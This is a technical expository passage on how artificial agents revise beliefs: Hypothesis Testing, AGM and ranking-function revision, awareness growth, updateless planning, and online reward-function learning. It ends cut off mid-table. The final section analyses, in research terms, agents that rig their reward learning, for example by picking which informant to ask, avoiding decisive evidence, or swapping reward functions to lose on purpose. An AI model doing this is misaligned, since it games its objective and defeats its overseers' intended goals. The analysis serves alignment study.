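In Ortoleva's Hypothesis Testing model, the agent has a threshold, several candidate priors, and a second-order prior that gives each candidate a probability.

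1. It begins with the candidate that has the highest second-order probability.
2. If that candidate gives the evidence a probability above the threshold, the agent conditionalises as usual.
3. Otherwise, it updates the second-order prior by Bayes' rule, switches to the candidate that is now most probable, and conditionalises that candidate on the evidence.

Suppose the monitoring agent is 90% confident that 1% of machines are faulty and 10% confident that half are, perhaps because a bad batch may have been delivered. The threshold is 0.05, and the agent learns that a machine set off the alarm in both of its two checks. The checks are independent given the machine's condition.

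| | Fault rate 0.01 | Fault rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of two alarms | 0.0106 | 0.406 |
| Second-order posterior | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Credence in a fault after two alarms | 0.77 | 0.997 |

An agent that kept the first prior would end with a credence of 0.77. The Hypothesis Testing agent rejects that prior, because 0.0106 is below the threshold, and switches to the second, which gives 0.997. A full Bayesian agent would average the two answers using the second-order posterior:

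0.19 × 0.77 + 0.81 × 0.997 ≈ 0.95

If there is a bad batch, Hypothesis Testing comes closest to the right answer. But it ignores a 19% chance that there isn't one, so 0.997 is overconfident by the agent's own second-order probabilities. The method is useful because the agent only has to work with one prior at a time, and averaging over many complicated models can take too much computation. The switch to a new prior is also an explicit event that a designer can log and review. As evidence accumulates, one candidate usually comes to dominate the second-order posterior, and a Hypothesis Testing agent that has switched to it will then nearly agree with the full average.

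In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) show that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the model is wrong. This undermines the idea that every departure from Bayes' rule is a mistake, but it doesn't establish that Hypothesis Testing is the right alternative.

If the agent bets by its current prior, this method exposes it to the Lewis–Teller Dutch book. Before the checks, its conditional credence in a fault given two alarms is 0.766, but it plans to move to 0.997 if it observes them. The guaranteed loss is 0.0106 × (0.997 − 0.766), or about £2.44 for every £1,000 staked.

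Small differences in the inputs can also produce large differences in the result. Suppose the agent hears a single alarm, and machines with no fault set it off 4.2% of the time. The first prior then gives an alarm a probability of 0.0506, just above the threshold, and the agent's credence in a fault rises to 0.18. With a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, the probability is 0.0496, so the agent switches priors and its credence rises to 0.96 instead. False-alarm rates are rarely measured precisely enough to justify such a difference. The full Bayesian average barely changes, from 0.573 to 0.579.

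The result also depends on how the agent groups its evidence. If it tests each alarm separately, the first has a probability of 0.0585 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.181. Both are above the threshold, so the agent keeps its first prior and ends at 0.77 instead of 0.997. If it tests the whole history, it reconsiders its prior too readily, because any long history is improbable. After 59 silent checks in a row, the probability of the history falls below 0.05, and the agent has to reconsider its prior even though it expected silence. It would then choose the same prior again. A better trigger is a predictive check on a summary of the data that the designer chose in advance.

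With a threshold of 0, the agent conditionalises whenever it can and switches priors only after an observation it had ruled out. Dominiak and colleagues prove that Ordered Surprises is a special case of this version of Hypothesis Testing, but the two can disagree. Suppose the three priors for the stopped machine have second-order probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the engineer has excluded the fuse, the motor and the bearing. The second prior gave this observation a probability of 1/8, so its weight is 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, while the third has a weight of 1/6. An agent using Hypothesis Testing switches to the third prior and becomes certain that the cause is sabotage, whereas one using Ordered Surprises becomes certain that it is the shaft. A full Bayesian average gives the shaft a credence of 0.2. When a designer has meaningful second-order probabilities and is able to average over the priors,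 there is little reason to accept either certainty.

### Beliefs without probabilities

For a system that stores beliefs as plain sentences, such as "the power is on", the normal reason for revision is an observation that contradicts one of them. The AGM theory sets out the conditions a reasonable revision must satisfy. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* gives a version with six postulates.

1. Closure: the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.
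2. Extensionality: logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same revision.
3. Success: the agent believes the new information.
4. Consistency: the new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the information contradicts itself.
5. Accretion: if the information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing.
6. Super-accretion: if B is compatible with what the agent would believe after learning A, then learning "A and B" has the same result as learning A and simply adding B.

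These postulates allow several responses to the same contradiction. Suppose an agent believes that the power is on and that the bulb works, and is sure that the light is on exactly when both are true. It then sees that the light is off. It could keep its belief about the power and conclude that the bulb is broken, or keep its belief about the bulb and conclude that the power is off. It could also suspend judgment between these two conclusions.

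To choose, the agent needs to know which possibilities are more plausible. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision rule satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when it comes from a ranking of all possible worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the new information. Boutilier adds probabilities within each level of this ranking. The agent finds the most plausible level that contains a world compatible with the observation, then conditionalises within it. If the observation was a serious possibility, this is ordinary conditionalisation. If it wasn't, the agent moves to a lower level, as it moves down the list in Ordered Surprises.

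Plausibility can be based on distance. The Dalal operator measures the distance between two worlds by counting the basic facts that differ, and selects the worlds nearest to the old beliefs. If the light is off, a broken bulb or a power cut alone changes two facts (the failure itself and the light), while both failures together change three, so the agent concludes that exactly one of them has occurred. *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* shows that revisions based on distance obey the AGM postulates and some extra ones about repeated revision.

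Haret (2021), in *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators*, uses distance to measure surprise, relative to the outcomes that the new information allows. For each world the agent believed possible, an outcome's relative surprise is its distance from that world minus the distance from that world to the nearest allowed outcome. The agent picks the allowed outcome whose largest relative surprise across those worlds is smallest.

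In Haret's example, an agent believes that either none of five countries will meet their emissions targets or exactly A, B, C and D will. It then learns that the outcome is either one of these two or exactly A, B and E. This is compatible with its beliefs, so under AGM it should change nothing. Haret's rule instead selects "A, B and E", which the agent had ruled out, because that outcome differs by three countries from each of the two the agent expected, while those two differ from each other by four. If the information also excludes "none", the rule switches to "A, B, C and D", so removing an option the agent hadn't chosen changes its choice. Haret shows that the rule violates accretion and super-accretion, and compares it to choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret. The rule makes more sense for choosing a cautious plan than for forming beliefs, because nothing the agent learned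 was evidence for "A, B and E".

### Ranking functions and repeated revision

The AGM postulates specify the agent's beliefs after one revision but not the new plausibility ranking it needs for the next. Ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, solve this by giving each possible world a rank, as in the salary survey example. The most plausible worlds have rank 0, and the rest have higher numbers. One can read the ranks as rough orders of magnitude of probability. If each step stands for a factor of 100, rank 2 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

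The rank of a proposition A is the lowest rank of any world in which A is true. Ranks given A follow a rule like Bayes' rule, with subtraction instead of division:

rank of a world given A = rank of the world − rank of A

When the agent learns A, it chooses how firmly to believe it. It shifts the ranks of all the worlds where A is true equally, so that the lowest becomes 0, and shifts the ranks of the worlds where A is false in the same way, so that the lowest equals the chosen firmness. In the table below, the agent first sees that the light is off, then tests the bulb and finds that it works, accepting each observation with a firmness of 2.

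| World | Initial rank | After "light off" | After "bulb works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on, bulb works (light on) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Power on, bulb broken (light off) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Power off, bulb works (light off) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Power off, bulb broken (light off) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The agent first concludes that the bulb is broken, because broken bulbs are more plausible than power cuts, and then concludes that the power is off. If it had accepted the first observation with a firmness of only 1, it would be undecided whether the power was off or it had been wrong about the light. A plain ordering of worlds can't represent this difference in the strength of evidence.

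Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed general rules for repeated revision in 1997. In the version Lin gives, the new information must be true in all the worlds that end up most plausible. The order among the worlds where it is true must stay the same, and so must the order among the worlds where it is false. No world where the information is true may become less plausible relative to one where it is false. Ranking functions satisfy these rules as long as the agent accepts an observation at least as firmly as it already believed it.

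The rules still allow very different methods of revision. Radical revision moves every world where the new information is true above every world where it is false. Conservative revision, which Boutilier favoured in a 1996 paper, moves only the most plausible worlds where the information is true to the top. With the initial order in the table, an agent using either method concludes that the bulb has failed when it sees that the light is off. If the agent then finds that the bulb works, it concludes that the power is off if it uses radical revision. An agent using conservative revision instead believes that the power and the light are both on, because the first observation barely changed the order. It has in effect forgotten what it saw, so conservative revision is a poor choice for an agent with reliable sensors. Radical revision has a different weakness, because it always trusts the latest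 report over all the earlier ones.

In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow consider repeated revision by contradictory information a pseudo-problem, because an agent can only learn what is true and truths never contradict one another. If two informants disagree, the agent has learned only what each of them said. An agent that stores its evidence in this form can work out its beliefs from all of it at once, using a single plausibility order. An agent needs rules for revising that order only if it can't keep its evidence.

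### Where AGM and Bayesian methods disagree

A common way to get plain beliefs from credences, called the Lockean view, is to believe whatever has a credence above some threshold. Suppose the monitoring agent's threshold is 0.95. It believes that the machine is sound, with a credence of 0.99, but not that the alarm will stay silent, which has a credence of only 0.9415. An alarm is therefore compatible with its beliefs, and accretion requires it to go on believing that the machine is sound. But the alarm lowers its credence that the machine is sound to 0.846, so on the Lockean view it should give up that belief.

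Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson compared AGM with Lockean revision in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (2019) and found that one disagreement between them depends on whether the Lockean threshold is above about 0.62, the inverse of the golden ratio. Suppose an agent believes p and q, and then learns p. Under AGM, its beliefs should not change, since it already believed p. A Lockean agent with a threshold of 0.6 could switch from believing q to believing that q is false. For example, it might have a credence of 0.61 in p, a credence of 0.62 that q is false given p, and certainty that q is true if p is false. Its initial credence in q is then 1 − 0.61 × 0.62, or about 0.62, and falls to 0.38 once it learns p. For a threshold t, such a reversal requires t² to be less than 1 − t, which is impossible once t reaches about 0.62.

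Lockean beliefs can also contradict one another. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Goodman and Salow reject the Lockean view for this reason. They keep AGM's requirements of consistency and closure, but argue that its other principles are too strong.

In one of their cases, a bag contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. Someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each, until they have just enough evidence to believe that the bag has more red balls. The last draw must have been red. A red ball multiplies the odds that the bag has more red balls by 1.2 and a black one multiplies them by 0.8, so if the next ball is black, the two draws together multiply the odds by 0.96. The odds are then slightly lower than before the last red draw, and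 the person should stop believing that the bag has more red balls. But a black ball was compatible with their beliefs, since even the bag with more red balls is 40% black. Accretion would therefore require them to keep the belief.

In a second case with the same structure, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and an observer believes that this will take at most ten flips. After seeing the first flip land tails, the observer should expect at most ten more flips, and so give up the belief that heads will come by the tenth flip. Again, the observation was compatible with the observer's earlier beliefs.

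A third well-known counterexample is less convincing. In Lin's version, adapted from one by Robert Stalnaker, someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. They learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so they suspend judgment about both but still believe that Satie is French. They then learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment about Satie as well, but accretion requires them to conclude that all three are French. Goodman and Salow point out that this conclusion can be defended, because only one of the original beliefs was wrong if all three are French, while two were wrong if all three are Italian. They also credit Ginger Schultheis with the observation that suspending judgment has an odd consequence. On the natural model of the case, the person would give up the belief about Satie whether they learned that Verdi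 and Satie were compatriots or that they weren't, and it is hard to see why someone should hold a belief that they would abandon either way.

Goodman and Salow propose instead that an agent should disregard a possibility if the agent's evidence excludes it, or if it is sufficiently less normal than some other possibility that the evidence allows. Small differences in normality don't count, so evidence can build up gradually until it justifies a belief, and a little contrary evidence can then make the agent lose that belief. Of the five principles they draw from AGM, they think only one holds without exception, which is that learning something the agent already believed should never make it reverse an opinion. A system that stores plain beliefs therefore has good reason to record which conclusions rest on accumulated evidence and to recheck them after every relevant observation, even one that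 contradicts no stored belief.

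## Adding possibilities the agent had never considered

Fallback priors and plausibility rankings help only if the agent's model includes the true explanation, even with a probability of 0. Suppose the monitoring agent's designer never thought of a sensor with crossed wires. The agent then has no credence in miswiring, not even 0, so no list of fallback priors will lead to it. The agent may also get no warning that its model is incomplete, because an alarm still has a positive predictive probability and the agent moves its credence in a fault to 0.154 as usual.

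Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, make the distinction exact by defining possibilities as states, each of which specifies the outcome of every available action. If an agent can repair a machine or leave it alone, and the machine will then either run or stop, there are 2² = 4 states. The agent might give one of them, such as "it stops if repaired and runs if left alone", a probability of 0. If the agent discovers a third outcome, such as a fire, there are 3² = 9 states, and it had not assigned any probability, even 0, to five of them. If it instead discovers a third action, such as replacing the machine, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states.

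Philosophers and economists call the addition of new possibilities awareness growth. It is an expansion if the new possibilities lie outside the old ones, and a refinement if they divide the old ones more finely. Karni and Vierø's example of an expansion is Columbus, who could allow for shipwreck or for reaching India, but not for finding an unknown continent.

### Why an agent can't list everything

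An agent could avoid awareness growth if it held every hypothesis from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent inside its world can't do this, because it is smaller than the world and has no room for a fully detailed model, which would have to include the agent itself. Much of the theory of Bayesian agents assumes realisability, meaning that the agent's prior gives the true environment a positive probability.

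One guarantee holds even without realisability. If the prior gives some forecaster a weight of 1/1,000, the agent's probability for any sequence of observations is at least 1/1,000 of the forecaster's. The agent's total surprisal can therefore exceed the forecaster's by at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence. This guarantee covers only prediction, so the agent may still never settle on a hypothesis, as with other misspecified models, and it may be badly wrong about hidden causes.

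Ray Solomonoff's prior extends this guarantee to every computable forecaster. It is defined by a universal computer running a program chosen by coin flips, so an n-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and no forecaster with such a program can beat the agent by more than about n bits. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses this prior to choose its actions. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and even trying every 100-bit program would mean running about 10³⁰ programs. AIXI can consider every computable world only because it has unlimited computing power, and the proofs that its actions are good still assume realisability. A real agent has to start with a short list of hypotheses and add to it.

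### Reverse Bayesianism

Conditionalisation can't add a hypothesis. If the agent's credences in "sound" and "faulty" sum to 1, they will still sum to 1 after any observation, which leaves nothing for miswiring. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, makes room by reducing all the old credences in the same proportion. For any two old states A and B:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

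Suppose the monitoring agent adds "the sensor is miswired" with a credence of 0.10. It multiplies its old credences by 0.9, so "sound" falls from 0.99 to 0.891 and "faulty" from 0.01 to 0.009. The odds between them are still 99 to 1. If the agent later rules out miswiring, conditionalisation restores the original credences, which gives the rule its name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and its attitude to risk stays the same, as do its preferences between actions that differ only in the old states. The rule follows mainly from the last assumption. If an agent would still exchange bets on "sound" for bets on "faulty" at the old rate, the ratio of its credences can't have changed. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

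The rule doesn't determine the 0.10, which has to come from another source, such as records of how often technicians miswire sensors. The agent also needs a likelihood for the new hypothesis. Suppose a miswired sensor sounds the alarm half the time, whatever the state of the machine.

| | Old prior | New prior | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, sensor working | 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.434 |
| Faulty, sensor working | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
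| Sensor miswired | not represented | 0.10 | 0.487 |

With a prior of 0.01 for miswiring instead of 0.10, the agent's credence in it after an alarm would be only 0.08.

It also matters when the agent thinks of the new hypothesis. Suppose it thinks of miswiring only after hearing the alarm. If it gives miswiring a credence of 0.10 and scales down its current credences, its credence in "faulty, sensor working" falls from 0.154 to 0.138. But if the 0.10 is the frequency of miswired sensors in general, the agent should add the hypothesis to its original prior and conditionalise on the alarm again, which lowers that credence to 0.079. An agent that has kept only its latest belief, not its observations, can't do this.

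The case for reverse Bayesianism is weaker than the case for conditionalisation. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew tried to extend the betting and accuracy arguments for conditionalisation to cases where an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. He found that in these cases the arguments support several different rules instead of one.

### When a new possibility changes the old odds

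The rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the choice between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. This should lower the odds of an affair relative to an innocent friendship, because the partner could have lied to keep the party secret.

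Refinements can have the same effect. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone wonders whether the foreign-language film at a cinema is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. They think the owner would choose an easy film, and they associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose they first gave each genre a probability of 50%. If they are now 80% confident that the language is easy, and think that 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, their credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

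Defenders of the rule could say that this person had reasoned carelessly and should already have favoured a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the person couldn't have made that inference before thinking of language difficulty. Another defence splits the change into two steps. The agent first adds the possibility without changing the old odds, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. This objection matters little for a specified agent, since its designer can program the two steps as one operation. But the designer still has to work out the new odds, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply.

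*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a harder problem by presenting two cases that have the same formal structure but need different answers.

In one example, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest has a credence of 0.5 that the singer is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord, then realises that there may be another tenant. It seems right to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, for example at 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the other tenant. The guest's credence that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

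In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an observer believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The observer then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The observer's credence in tails should stay at 0.5, and only the credence in a lion should fall. Treating this case like the first would keep heads and the lion equally likely, at 0.4 each, which would make tails more likely than heads even though the coin is fair.

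Steele and Stefánsson respond by keeping the old odds only between propositions to which the new possibility is irrelevant. Mahtani shows that a formal version of this rule still gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule would keep their odds equal. She argues that no formal restriction can separate the two cases. They differ in attitudes that the initial credences leave out. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend of Bob's would be astonished, even if neither had considered the possibility.

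The monitoring agent's case is like the coin. Crossed wires have no effect on the machine, so 1% of machines with miswired sensors are faulty too, and the agent's total credence in a fault is still 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01. But if the agent had assumed that only motors could fail and then discovered that bearings can too, its credence in a fault should rise, as the credence in a tenant did. A program with two entries in a table has no hidden attitudes to draw on, so somebody has to tell it which kind of case it is in. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) accordingly separates awareness growth into two stages, in which the agent first works out how its old possibilities fit into the new set and only then extends its credences. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable default for the second stage when the possibilities are mutually exclusive and the new one does not affect the odds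 between the others.

### New theories and "none of the above"

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of new theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Earman's example of a physics student who has just heard of general relativity. She first learns that the theory implies a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory does not imply. She rightly lowers her credence in Newton's theory, but not by conditionalisation, because she had no earlier credence in a fact about a theory she had never heard of.

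One answer is that all the agent's credences were conditional on the truth lying among the theories she had considered. Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon sketched this view, and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed it. If two old theories have odds of 1 to 2, adding a new one makes the odds 1 to 2 to x. The conditional credence in the first theory falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + x) because the condition now includes the new theory. Earman objected that decisions need unconditional credences. The usual reply is that people often make decisions under simplifying assumptions. This is true, but it gives an agent no way to allow for the chance that an assumption is false.

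An agent can allow for that chance by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose the monitoring agent gives 0.10 to "something else is wrong". When it thinks of miswiring, it can move 0.06 of this to the new hypothesis and keep 0.04 in reserve, without changing its credences in "sound" and "faulty". Steele and Stefánsson report a proposal by Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the size of the reserve on the agent's past experience of limited awareness. If 20 of the last 200 breakdowns had a cause that wasn't on the list at the time, a reserve of 0.10 would be reasonable.

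A catch-all has no definite likelihood. If "something else" gives an alarm a probability of 0.5, the agent's credence in it rises from 0.10 to 0.487 when the alarm sounds. If it gives an alarm a probability of 0.05, the credence falls to 0.087. The designer can only guess which is right, and choosing a number turns the catch-all into one more specific hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else" without some grasp of the full set of possibilities. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls and argues that standard Bayesianism handles awareness growth well, by treating it as a refinement of what the agent could already distinguish.

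A catch-all is useful to a designer even if its probability is rough, because it stops the agent from becoming certain of the best hypothesis on a bad list. To use the catch-all in decisions, the agent also needs to know how good or bad an unknown outcome would be. Karni and Vierø (2014) model agents that assign both a probability to discovering something they can't yet imagine and a utility to it.

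### Plans made under a smaller model

Awareness growth also affects plans. A plan may not cover a situation its author never imagined, or may require an action that turns out to be impossible. The problem is worst for an updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best according to its prior instead of choosing again after each observation. *Embedded Agency* notes that following such a policy makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation.

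The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* describes two ways an agent can respond when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best according to that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with what it has already done.

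The post's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Alice therefore plans never to swerve, and expects the other driver to foresee this and swerve. The other driver keeps going instead, and Alice only then considers that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

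Let p be the prior probability that Alice should have given to such drivers. Under that prior, never swerving has an expected value of −10p, since an ordinary driver would give way. Swerving whenever the other driver keeps going has an expected value of −1, since every driver would then keep going. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 0.1.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old plan | Keeps going | Keeps going |
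| Chooses afresh from current beliefs | Swerves | Swerves |
| Re-derives the plan from the revised prior | Keeps going | Swerves |

At p = 0.05, the open-minded agent keeps going even though a crash is now certain. It accepts the crash because the same policy makes the other 95% of drivers give way. Anyone who finds this absurd is objecting to updateless choice in general, and open-mindedness doesn't answer that objection.

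### Exploiting an agent by making it aware of something

Open-mindedness gives other agents a new way to manipulate Alice. Suppose an ordinary driver knows that Alice would settle on p = 0.2 if she thought of drivers who never swerve. That driver can keep going on purpose to make her think of them, so that she swerves and gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have made the same driver give way and got 0.

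The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a compromise in which the agent revises its plan unless that would expose it to this kind of exploitation. In Chicken, this means never swerving. By the revised prior with p = 0.2, never swerving is worth −2 and swerving is worth −1. An agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be safe from exploitation. The post favours following the best policy, on the grounds that Alice would have chosen to swerve if she had known about such drivers from the start.

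A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objects that if agents revise their priors whenever they see something unexpected, each has a reason to be the first to commit to some outlandish strategy, so that the others will take it into account and give in. The post's defenders reply that opponents gain only by revealing possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about at the outset. This is too optimistic, because an opponent can reveal only the possibilities that favour a concession.

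How exposed the agent is depends largely on how it sets the new prior. If Alice treated every newly discovered type of driver as being as likely as the ordinary type, she would put p at 0.5, and any opponent could make her swerve. If she used accident records showing that one driver in a hundred never swerves, p would be 0.01 and she would keep going. An ordinary driver would predict this and give way, but she would crash into the rare driver who never swerves.

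## Updating what the agent is trying to achieve

An agent can be unsure about its objective as well as about the world. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they start with a simple reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and then find that the agent scores well in some way they never intended. Alternatively, the agent can learn the reward function from people's answers, ratings or corrections.

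Learning what to achieve is an ordinary problem of inference if the agent finishes learning before it starts to act. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn and act at the same time. The actions of such an agent affect what it learns, and it does better by its own measure if it learns that its task is easy.

In this model, a reward function gives a number to each complete history, from the agent's first action to its last observation. A reward-function learning process gives probabilities over reward functions for each complete history. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect by whichever reward function the agent ends up with:

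value of policy π = sum over complete histories h of P(h | π) × [sum over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R(h)]

The agent's policy affects which history occurs, and the history determines both the reward function and the score under it. The agent can therefore raise its value by performing better on a given reward function, or by bringing about a history that leads to a reward function that gives higher scores. The definition of a learning process covers both a robot that asks its owner what to do and a robot that writes its own instructions.

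### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so she can get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function. The value of asking a parent is 10 times the probability that the parent says "banker", plus the probability that the parent says "doctor".

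The child follows the same rule throughout, but the properties of the rule depend on her prior over what her parents would say.

| Prior over the parents' answers | P("banker") from mother | P("banker") from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
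| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child is only learning a fact about the environment that the child's actions don't determine. Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns probabilities over reward functions to each possible environment, and the agent's probabilities over reward functions after any history are the average of those the rule assigns, weighted by the agent's posterior over environments. Here the rule is that banking is right if both parents would say so, and medicine is right otherwise.

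If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her career by choosing which parent to ask. This makes the process riggable, and she isn't learning anything by asking. Asking her mother is worth 10 and asking her father is worth 1.

The case in the middle row is less obvious. Each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so she can't make either one more likely by choosing whom to ask. But suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If she asks her mother, she becomes certain that banking is right. She could be in this environment, so banking must be right in it. If she asks her father, the same reasoning shows that medicine must be right in it. Both can't be true, so she isn't discovering a fact about her parents, and her choice of parent determines which career is right whenever they disagree.

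### Unriggable learning and the martingale property

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This applies the martingale property to reward, so the agent's current average over reward functions must equal its expected average after any action it could take.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the work of Armstrong and colleagues, illustrates this with an agent whose reward function depends on a coin that has landed out of sight. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of one of two reward functions, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it stays undecided between them. The average is half of each in both cases, so looking changes only the agent's certainty. If the agent can instead set the coin to heads, it moves the average entirely to the heads reward function, which makes the process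 riggable.

A predictable change in the agent's credence about the coin is legitimate, as it was when the monitoring agent ordered a repair. The error is in the learning process, which treats the coin's new state as evidence about what somebody wanted.

Some riggable processes look like careful learning. In another example from the post, an agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It will accept a guard's answer once it is 99% confident that the guard is truthful. Suppose it is 98% confident that the truthful guard is the one who will probably say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The agent then does better by its own measure if it stops investigating, because one more piece of evidence would commit it to cake. A confidence threshold meant as a safeguard can therefore give the agent a reason to stay just below it.

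Another post, *Reward function learning*, describes a flaw in the value formula, which can also reward an agent for justifying what it has already done. The final reward function scores the whole history, including what happened before the agent learned that function. A child who had already spent ten years at a bank would have a reason to ask her mother rather than her father, so that those years would count.

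### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a simulation on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts one square east of the father and two squares west of the mother. Money lies directly north of it and a stethoscope directly south. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which function is correct. If it asks nobody, the learning process gives each function a probability of 1/2, even when the agent knows what its parents would say.

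The experimenters trained two agents. The standard agent used this learning process, while for the counterfactual agent the correct reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times for each prior. They counted the mother's answer as the truth. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned.

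| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own process | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Asks father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

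In the first row, the standard agent visits its mother unnecessarily. It knows that she will say "banker", but its learning process gives the banker function full probability only after she has said it. The agent takes five moves to visit her and return to the money, whereas the counterfactual agent reaches it in one.

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Its reward function then remains half the banker's, and getting the money gives it ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, whereas asking its father and fetching the stethoscope would give it 0.7. Under the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing, so the agent only loses 0.1 for the move.

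Both failures break the martingale property in the same way. If an agent is sure its credence in "doctor" will be 1 after asking, that credence should already be 1. But the learning process keeps it at 1/2, and the agent then accepts a loss to reach the answer it likes or avoid the one it doesn't.

The process in the third row is unriggable, so the failure is different. The agent asks its father because he is closer. If the parents agree, which happens half the time, it gets 5.2 on average. If they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. The overall average is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45.

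The experiments show that an ordinary training method finds these policies without anyone designing the agent to cheat. They are not evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, because all these values follow from the rewards by simple arithmetic.

### Reversing an unriggable process

An agent can exploit an unriggable process in worse ways than by asking the nearer parent. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The agent has an even chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent would win half its games by trying, the swap raises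 its value from about 0.5 to about 1, because it can reliably lose on purpose.

The martingale property fixes only the average reward function. It doesn't prevent the agent from changing which reward function goes with which situation, or from settling early which one it will have. Suppose a household robot has to wait an hour for its owner, who is equally likely to ask for cooking or cleaning. If the robot can set its own switch to cooking or cleaning by tossing a coin, the average stays the same and the robot gains an hour of work, but half the time it does the wrong task.

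Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This sounds like a repair, but the two processes give every policy the same value, so the agent behaves exactly as before. In the career example with four equally likely combinations, the counterpart has these reward functions:

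| Parents' answers | Reward function |
|---|---|
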